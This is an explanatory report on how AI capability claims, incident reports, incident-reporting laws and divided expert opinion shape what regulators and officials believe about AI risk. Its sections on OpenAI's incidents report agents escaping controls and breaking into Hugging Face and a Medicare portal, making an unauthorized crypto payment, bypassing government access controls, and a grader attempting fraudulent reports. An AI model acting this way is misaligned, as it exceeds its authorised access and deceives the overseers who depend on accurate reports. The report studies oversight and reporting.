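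*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it specifies how the evaluators elicited the performance. The right configuration depends on whose use the test is meant to predict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources available to the people who might cause the harm. A hacker needs only one success and can see whether an attack has worked, so a test that allows thousands of attempts with feedback may be realistic. For a government worried about well-funded hackers, AISI's figure of 14 hours is more useful than its original figure of 2.

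## Which failures get reported as incidents

Even in a well-funded test, evaluators find only the failures they think to look for. Companies and regulators learn about many others from incident reports, which describe how an AI system caused harm or came close to it. People's opinions of a system probably affect which failures they report.

### From failure to report

A user's report depends on five steps. The user tries the system, it fails, the user notices, the user blames the system and not their own request, and the user decides to report it. The expected number of reports is therefore

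reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share blamed on the system × share reported

where each share counts only the failures that got through the previous step. The table compares 1,000 enthusiasts with 1,000 sceptics, using invented numbers.

| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per person | 100 | 5 |
| Total uses | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 2,000 (2%) | 250 (5%) |
| Noticed | 600 (30%) | 200 (80%) |
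| Blamed on the system | 180 (30%) | 180 (90%) |
| Reported | 36 (20%) | 36 (20%) |

The enthusiasts have eight times as many failures as the sceptics, but both groups send 36 reports, so anyone who sees only the reports would think they had the same amount of trouble. Dividing by the amount of use is also misleading, because sceptics send 20 times as many reports per use but have only 2.5 times as many failures per use.

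Trends in the number of reports can mislead too. Suppose an update halves the failures enthusiasts encounter to 1,000, while a scandal makes them warier, so that they notice 60% of failures and blame the system for 60% of those. They will send 72 reports, twice as many as before, even though the system fails half as often.

The distortion should be smaller for obvious disasters. Almost everyone notices a deleted database, but people can easily miss a wrong figure in a long document.

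There is some evidence that enthusiasts and sceptics differ in how much they use AI and how many failures they notice. Daily users trusted AI more than weekly users did in Stack Overflow's survey, and people who liked AI missed more of its errors in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures. The evidence on blame is less direct.

### Blame for AI errors

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies of how the public reacts when an algorithm's decision harms someone. The last study was meant to test whether people blame an AI system more when they see it as autonomous, but it failed to change how autonomous the system seemed. Participants' written explanations suggested that a more basic factor was whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. That attitude is different from trust, so a sceptic who thinks blaming software makes no sense may still report that it doesn't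 work.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) is more relevant to reporting because it covers causes as well as blame. In its first experiment, participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI as more blameworthy than the user, more of a cause of the harm and better able to foresee it. The user's request was innocent and hacking is a crime, so an engineer whose vague request produced a faulty spreadsheet might divide the blame differently.

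The findings conflict even for one kind of accident. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human driver had both made mistakes, and work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more. Respondents in research by Lima and colleagues held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

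The participants in these studies were judging other people's cases. Someone judging their own failure has more at stake. They might blame the tool to save face, or blame the prompt if they have often heard that bad results come from bad prompts. None of these studies measured whether people who trust AI report fewer of its failures. Enthusiasts plausibly blame the system less often than sceptics do, but the 30% and 90% in the example are guesses.

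### Under-reporting in medicine and aviation

Medicine has much better figures on how many failures never reach a regulator. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*

Doctors don't reliably report even severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Reporting rates were much higher in Australian research, at 71.6% for 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5% for 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction.

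This range makes the true number of failures harder to estimate than the low median does. If reporters always missed the same share, a regulator could multiply the number of reports by a constant. But each Canadian report stood for 25 cases, while each Australian report of a severe skin reaction stood for about 1.4. An AI regulator that receives ten reports about one product and five about another can't tell which fails more often without knowing what share of failures each group of users reports.

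Comparisons over time have the same problem. Reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions. Drugs may have been doing more harm, or doctors had become more willing to report it.

Some people stay silent for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the product. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals didn't know how to report a reaction. Others fear the consequences of reporting. US aviation tries to reduce that fear by having NASA, not the regulator, collect confidential safety reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An employee whose AI agent has deleted something important has similar reason to fear reporting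 it.

Missing reports can also make trust look justified. *Why are there deadly drugs?* argues that reports with too little detail give doctors and patients a false sense of security. The enthusiasts in the example would have the same problem if they used the system's record to decide how carefully to check its output, because they would find 36 failures instead of 2,000.

### Three reporting laws

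New laws on AI incidents put the duty to report mainly on developers. The deadlines below come from AI CERTs, a certification company, for the EU, from the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack for California, and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* for New York. (Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose ones.)

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
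|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for widespread infringements or harm to critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | Most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
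| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office will also supervise systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model and receive serious-incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

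Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose hospital software ranks a patient as low priority, a nurse accepts the ranking and the patient dies. A provider with a high opinion of its software may blame the nurse, who was supposed to catch such mistakes. The Act also covers indirect harm, so the provider should probably report the death anyway, but someone at the company still has to recognize the connection.

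In California, whether a failure counts as an incident depends mainly on how serious it is. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the threshold for a catastrophe as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Two experts who disagree about how dangerous a model is could easily disagree about whether its deception qualifies.

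In California, a developer must explain why each incident it reports qualifies, but the law doesn't require it to explain why it left others out. Outsiders will have trouble checking those decisions because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's first summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. However, CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so such an employee can take a concern elsewhere if they think the company has misjudged an event.

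New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it may not produce faster reports. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), the 72 hours start when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that took six weeks to decide that and reported two days later would be on time. Berman and Oberfield also note that companies can qualify their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did, which is another judgement about causes. They wrote before the governor signed the final version of the law in March 2026. That version gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department may be able to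 limit such delays.

### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers documented another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI then said it had not disclosed the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

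OpenAI had treated the break-in as harm to another company's security and the wiki edits as a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The distinction is reasonable, but it meant that whether the public heard about the behaviour depended on what staff thought it signified. OpenAI also said that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers neither authorized nor wanted. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

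American law would not have required disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary procedure that OpenAI adopted in September. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually involving third parties, take longer. Employees who think the reviewers wrongly rejected a case can appeal to senior leadership. The procedure addresses disagreement between experts better than the laws do, because one worried employee is enough to start a review, but the company still makes the final decision.

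By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four most recently published all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

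An automated grader was checking the hospital research as it happened, but it flagged the problem inconsistently, marking some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect. So a developer can fail to notice failures, much as a user can, because its checks focus on whether the answer looks right. In October, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which suggests that earlier monitoring had gaps.

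### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.

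On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, about a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified and used. OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. It sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

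Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 before it told the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second came after OpenAI knew what had happened, and the company accepts that it should have acted faster. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the breaches and its response to them.

None of this shows that OpenAI's staff trusted their models too much, since the company was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in and had many runs to search. Kai Chen, OpenAI's alignment research lead, told Axios that the incidents happened because security controls were insufficient and models had advanced faster than expected. Many security experts put more weight on the controls. This disagreement can affect which incidents get recorded, because someone who sees a break-in as an ordinary security failure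 may never file it as an AI incident.

### Counting incidents from public records

Companies that disclose more can also look worse than their rivals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an AI agent found in public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may not have misbehaved more often than OpenAI's. A developer that published nothing would add no incidents to this part of the list.

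News coverage can fill some of the gaps, but it is selective too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public incident monitor. Its entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) cites a news article as the reason for classifying the event as an incident. A dramatic break-in at a well-known company will reach such a monitor quickly, but two thousand wrong answers that nobody noticed will not.

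### When reports flood in

A report also needs someone to read it. Suppose a software project receives 20 vulnerability reports a month, four of them real. Checking each report takes an hour, and catching a real flaw early saves ten. The team spends 20 hours to save 40. Then people start sending another 80 worthless reports written with AI. The team would now spend 100 hours to save the same 40, so it would make sense to stop reading, even though the four good reports are as useful as ever. (These numbers are invented too.)

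curl's maintainers faced this problem. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* recalls that Stenberg was already "fed up" with AI-written bug reports in 2025 and was still complaining about their quality at the beginning of 2026. He ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, on the reporting platform HackerOne. curl later returned to HackerOne because it was better than GitHub for managing reports.

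By May, when he wrote about the Mythos scan, Stenberg was receiving many good reports from researchers who used AI well. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, and better models probably helped, but curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

The maintainers saw the improvement because they had kept reading. The hot stove effect affects people who read reports as well as users, so a team that started deleting AI-written reports in 2025 might still be deleting them. Such a team may also distrust the AI tools more than the people using them, although a flood of bad reports about software flaws is stronger evidence about the senders than about what the best tools can find.

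Regulators could face the same problem. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but "may review" the public's. This saves a small office from having to review thousands of complaints about bad chatbot answers. It also means that a user's report may go unread even when the user has noticed a real incident and correctly blamed the system.

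## How divided experts shape policymakers' view of risk

Officials have to decide how dangerous AI is while experts give them opposite answers. Their views depend on whether they use AI themselves, which experts they hear and which striking results they remember. Surveys show what officials do and think much better than why they think it, so the link from expert verdicts to policy is mostly an inference.

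### Officials who use AI and officials who don't

More than two dozen members of Congress and state governors told Axios they had never or rarely used AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Others use it constantly. Senator John Hickenlooper couldn't believe that any colleague went without it, and Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. These politicians happened to talk to reporters, so their answers don't show what share of Congress avoids AI.

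Some of the non-users think personal experience is unnecessary. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that covers energy and commerce, said that nobody has to take heroin to know that it needs regulating. This is a fair answer to whether AI should be regulated, but it helps less with how, because a legislator deciding which models need government approval has to know roughly what they can do. Using a chatbot is still a poor way to find out about the most dangerous abilities, since everyday tasks such as summarizing emails don't show whether a model can break into a bank.

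A little experience with AI may even mislead policymakers. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI use he was familiar with was a tool that tries to summarize email chains and often gets them wrong. Kaine has also read a lot about AI, but a colleague who hadn't might judge the whole technology by that tool. Senators who want to see better tools in use will have trouble, because their offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

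Experts disagree about how much people miss by using only free AI products. In Eadicicco's February 2026 CNN article *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University calls it "misguided" to judge AI by free services alone. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sees no big difference between free and paid versions, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into the free ones.

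Senator Angus King has a more specific opinion: he finds Claude very useful for data but is careful with its analysis. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) reports that during a hearing in April he took out his phone and asked Claude about wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. Trusting Claude for that particular function is sensible, but he can't learn from it how well the same company's models can hack.

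The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of state legislative staff in the US had used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% the year before. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* describes some British members of parliament who use it every day and others who avoid it altogether. Researchers who looked for signs of AI writing in Swedish parliamentary motions estimated that AI had helped produce nearly 10% of them in the 2025–26 session, according to *Calls for greater transparency*, from Edinburgh Napier University. Such estimates don't rely on politicians being honest about their AI use, but the software used to make them can mistake human writing for AI's.

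In March 2026, Axios' *America's next class war* reported that people in Washington, D.C., had adopted Claude at four times the rate expected for a city of its size, but it also described Washington as debating AI "in the abstract". Both could be true, because the adoption figure covers everyone in the city who uses Claude, and only a tiny share of them write AI laws.

### Does using AI change policy views?

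Shared experience of AI doesn't seem to produce agreement about policy. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March. Most used AI in their work, and only 3% thought people should avoid it. But 73% of the Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of the Republicans, who were more likely to prefer state regulation. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is probably 11 people.

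*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) links personal use to policy views more directly, although its questions covered only AI systems that might have experiences. Members of the public who used generative AI more often saw less danger in such systems and were less likely to support banning them. Among AI researchers, heavier use was significantly correlated with only one opinion, greater support for developers who try to build such systems. These correlations can't show that use changed anyone's mind. Using AI may reassure people, but people who already like AI also use it more.

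Local US officials became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release, which doesn't fit the idea that familiarity simply reassures people. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later, after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. News coverage of AI's risks also grew sharply that year, and the two surveys can't separate its effect from that of trying ChatGPT.

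In 2023, 52% of these officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed, so most of them would have to rely on somebody else's judgement.

### Choosing whom to believe

An official who feels uninformed has to choose experts before knowing which of them are right. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combined a survey of 129 US state legislators with four case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. It found that early laws often had support from both parties, apparently in part because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and AI became tied to subjects that the parties already fought over.

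Jacobson and colleagues describe how advocates for a law recruited credible academics and steered the proposal towards policy areas with less partisan conflict. Advocates can recruit academics more easily when experts disagree, because they can find a well-qualified person to support almost any position. The survey had a response rate of about 2% and predates ChatGPT, so it may not describe legislators now.

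*AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) argues that rival factions of experts usually promote their views without acknowledging alternatives, and that lawmakers who miss the subtext may misunderstand what is at stake. Some of these experts hope to make money, and others are mainly concerned with national security.

Inviting both sides to a hearing only partly solves the problem, because one enthusiast and one sceptic look the same whether experts are split 50–50 or 95–5. In the death penalty experiments by Guess and Coppock, people's views shifted in the direction of whichever evidence the researchers showed them. If officials respond to testimony in the same way, whoever picks the witnesses has a lot of influence over what those officials believe. But the experiments tested members of the public reading about studies, and an official who distrusts a witness's employer may react differently.

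A policymaker's party can matter more than any expert's testimony. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but differed more about what to do. So two officials who accept the same expert's account of the risk may still vote differently.

Experts sometimes try to overcome their divisions with a joint statement. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the same wording. In July 2023, 70% of American voters polled agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The two groups differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain the gap, and neither survey tested whether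 the signatures had persuaded anyone.

### The private warning about Mythos

Officials responded to Mythos Preview before most of the public argument about it began. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

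The chief executives of Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America attended the meeting. JPMorgan's was invited but couldn't come. The public heard about the meeting two days later, when Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News and called it appropriate.

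The meeting produced no rules and no written record. This is the main complaint in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Notice & Comment commentary by Cornell law student Ovais Rehman Shah. Anthropic had consulted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and privately briefed senior officials on the results of its own tests. Shah notes that the factual basis for the warning remains undocumented, so outsiders can't check it. They also can't tell which experts the officials asked, or whether any of them disagreed with Anthropic.

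The best-known independent verdicts came later. Stenberg wrote in May that the excitement was mostly marketing. In a review published in June, Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting flaws, which was the part of the warning that mattered most to banks. Waiting for the experts to finish arguing would have delayed officials by two months. Officials were right to act on the developer's account this time, but a developer can exaggerate, and an official with no other evidence would have had no way to tell.

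Shah wants regulators to set out in advance what would justify another such meeting. One condition would be a credible technical assessment that a model's hacking abilities materially exceed what was possible before. Regulators would also send a confidential written summary to everyone who attended, and the banks would pass it to their boards' risk committees. Officials may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and a written warning limits what regulators can do later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already working out what the warning required of the banks, without help from the agencies that gave it. The proposal does not say who would make the technical assessment, which is a serious gap because the developer may be the only one with full access to the model.

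### Trump's "hoax" and task force

President Donald Trump's public statements on AI risk changed within three weeks. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

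Experts had been issuing unusually stark warnings about AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for cooperation to control the pace of AI development.

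The timing doesn't show that these warnings changed Trump's mind. They began before he used the word "hoax", so they evidently didn't persuade him at first. He may have been responding to voters instead. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A task force can also have aims other than safety. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so he may not have changed his mind much about policy.

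### Results that outlast their evidence

Officials also form impressions through news coverage of research. Eadicicco listed METR's study, which found a 19% slowdown, among those that had "poured cold water" on claims about AI's abilities. METR took the measurements in early 2025, about a year before the article, and published very different follow-up data the same month the article appeared. The article mentioned that the tools were from early 2025, but it stated the result as a fact about "developers", when METR had tested 16 people on projects they knew extremely well.

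One article can't show how common this is, and there is no sign that it influenced any official. It does show how a writer can repeat a study's number without its limits. "19% slower" is easy to quote, but METR's follow-up is much harder to quote correctly because it came with two wide confidence intervals and a warning that developers had withheld the tasks where AI helped most.

Alarming results can influence officials for just as long as reassuring ones. Notice & Comment describes Mythos Preview as able to find hidden flaws at a scale and speed beyond any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic had grounds for saying something like this in April, but Epoch AI later found the model's advantage in finding flaws much less certain than its advantage in exploiting them. Officials will overestimate the model's ability to find flaws if they remember only the first claim, and underestimate its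 ability to exploit them if they remember only Stenberg's single vulnerability.

Slow legislation makes this worse. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of its high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 or later. By then, any test result that influenced their wording will be several model generations out of date.

### Present abilities and future dangers

Better test results would correct some of these mistakes but settle only part of the disagreement among experts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments between AI "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A test can answer a factual question, such as whether a model can take over a simulated computer network. Whether much more capable models would escape human control is largely a causal question about systems that nobody has built, and how much risk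 is acceptable is a moral question that no test can answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, examined how far evidence could reduce disagreement about the future dangers of AI. In spring 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were all subject experts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction in many fields, and the other two were subject experts.

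Over eight weeks, sceptical and worried participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
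|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| At the end | 20% | 0.12% |

Even the small fall in the worried group's estimates owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

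The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities to act on their own. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Knowing exactly what AI can do in 2030 would therefore leave nearly all of their disagreement in place. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group reasoned from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

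This was a small group, chosen because its members disagreed strongly. It met before today's AI agents existed, so the same people might answer differently now. The two sides were much closer on a broader question. When asked how likely severe harms were over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%.

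An official can't simply average such estimates, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the log-odds, another standard way to combine forecasts, gives 1.7%. But the choice of method may matter less than it seems. If the catastrophe were extinction, even the sceptics' 0.12% would mean nearly ten million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. One sceptic thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk of a disaster on that scale called for the same policy.

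A single scale from sceptic to believer also leaves out positions that combine parts of both. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and, separately, whether they do the same for the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but neglect the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's progress because they think little else could protect society. Others focus on the obstacles and want to keep existing institutions as they are.

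Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI can speed up some work while other steps stay slow. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think this should start a discussion of how to make trials faster and more efficient, not end the argument about whether AI will cure diseases. On risk, they want governments to rely on many defences, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

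They blame the polarization between the other camps partly on how few people share their position. This is an opinion, not a measurement, and they gave it while announcing their new research organization, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap it would fill. Still, officials can use the chart to question any witness, because an expert who predicts slow change may think either that the models are weak or that they are powerful but hospitals, courts and companies will take years to adapt.

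### A sceptic's worries

A low opinion of AI's abilities can make someone less worried about one danger and more worried about another. An expert who thinks a model is bad at hacking will see less need to keep it from criminals, but may be alarmed to hear that a hospital has bought it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, but it also cites a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases.

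Doubts about AI acting on its own can also shift attention to the people using it. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) are likewise sceptical about "rogue" AI but warn that the systems still pose risks. An official who assumes that sceptics are unconcerned would misunderstand all three.

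The same model can be useful to hackers and too unreliable for hospitals. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, whereas each failure in a hospital may harm a patient. Evidence that a model is unreliable is therefore a good reason to keep it out of hospitals, but only weak evidence that it is safe to release to everyone.

### Can division protect policy from error?

Expert disagreement can be good for policy. If every security expert had accepted Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, nobody would have had much reason to examine it, and officials would know less about which of its abilities were new. Disagreement can also stop a government from turning one group's mistake into law.

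How much protection it gives depends on how officials use it. Suppose an expert recommends restricting a model 80% of the time when a restriction is needed and 20% of the time when it isn't. An official can follow one such expert, act only if two agree, or act if either of the two recommends it. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the error rates are:

| Rule | Restricts needlessly | Fails to restrict when needed |
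|---|---|---|
| Follow one expert | 20% | 20% |
| Act only if both agree | 4% | 36% |
| Act if either recommends it | 36% | 4% |

Waiting for agreement prevents most needless restrictions but nearly doubles the chance of failing to act when action is needed. That is a good trade if restrictions are costly and hard to reverse, but not if the harm from failing to act is permanent, as it might be when a company publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

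The second expert adds nothing if both rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, because all three rules then have error rates of 20%. Two experts who had read only Anthropic's test results would have given Bessent and Powell little more protection than one. In April, this mattered less than it might have, because an unnecessary warning to banks does little harm. An unnecessary ban on releasing the model would have done much more harm, so a ban would have needed evidence from someone other than its developer.

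## Ways to make expert verdicts comparable

An official who gets two conflicting opinions of a model needs to know whether the experts tested the same version on the same kind of work. The cheapest remedy is for experts to state their conditions: the exact model version, the date, the tools and instructions, the tasks, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. With those conditions added, Stenberg's remark that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing" might read:

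In spring 2026, another person ran one scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code with Claude Mythos Preview. The model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, and curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes in the same code. The scan did not test whether the model could exploit flaws.

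Mozilla's engineers could accept all of this without changing their minds about Firefox. A complete version would also include the operator's instructions, computing budget and number of attempts.

The number of attempts matters because short runs of success prove little. A system that fails on a quarter of attempts will still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A hundred successes in a row would be good evidence that a system fails on fewer than 3% of attempts.

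Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, kept a much fuller record when they tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. They fixed the model version and settings, ran the system three times on each video, and published the raw outputs so others could check the analysis without access to the model. Few working experts will do all this, and people using a chat app often can't fix the version.

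### The same tasks for everyone

Stating the conditions shows that two experts did different work, but not what they would think if they had done the same work. Finding that out requires someone to assign them the same tasks. Assigning tasks also prevents the problem in METR's second trial, where developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

METR has considered several ways around that problem, each with a drawback. It could give everyone fixed tasks, but tasks on unfamiliar code would provide less evidence about the work that made its original trial unusual, which developers chose from their own projects. It could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would gain by withholding a task, but enthusiasts would have even more reason to refuse to take part. The result would also be less precise, because developers differ a lot in speed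 and there would be only 57 random assignments, one per developer, instead of more than 800, one per task. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules.

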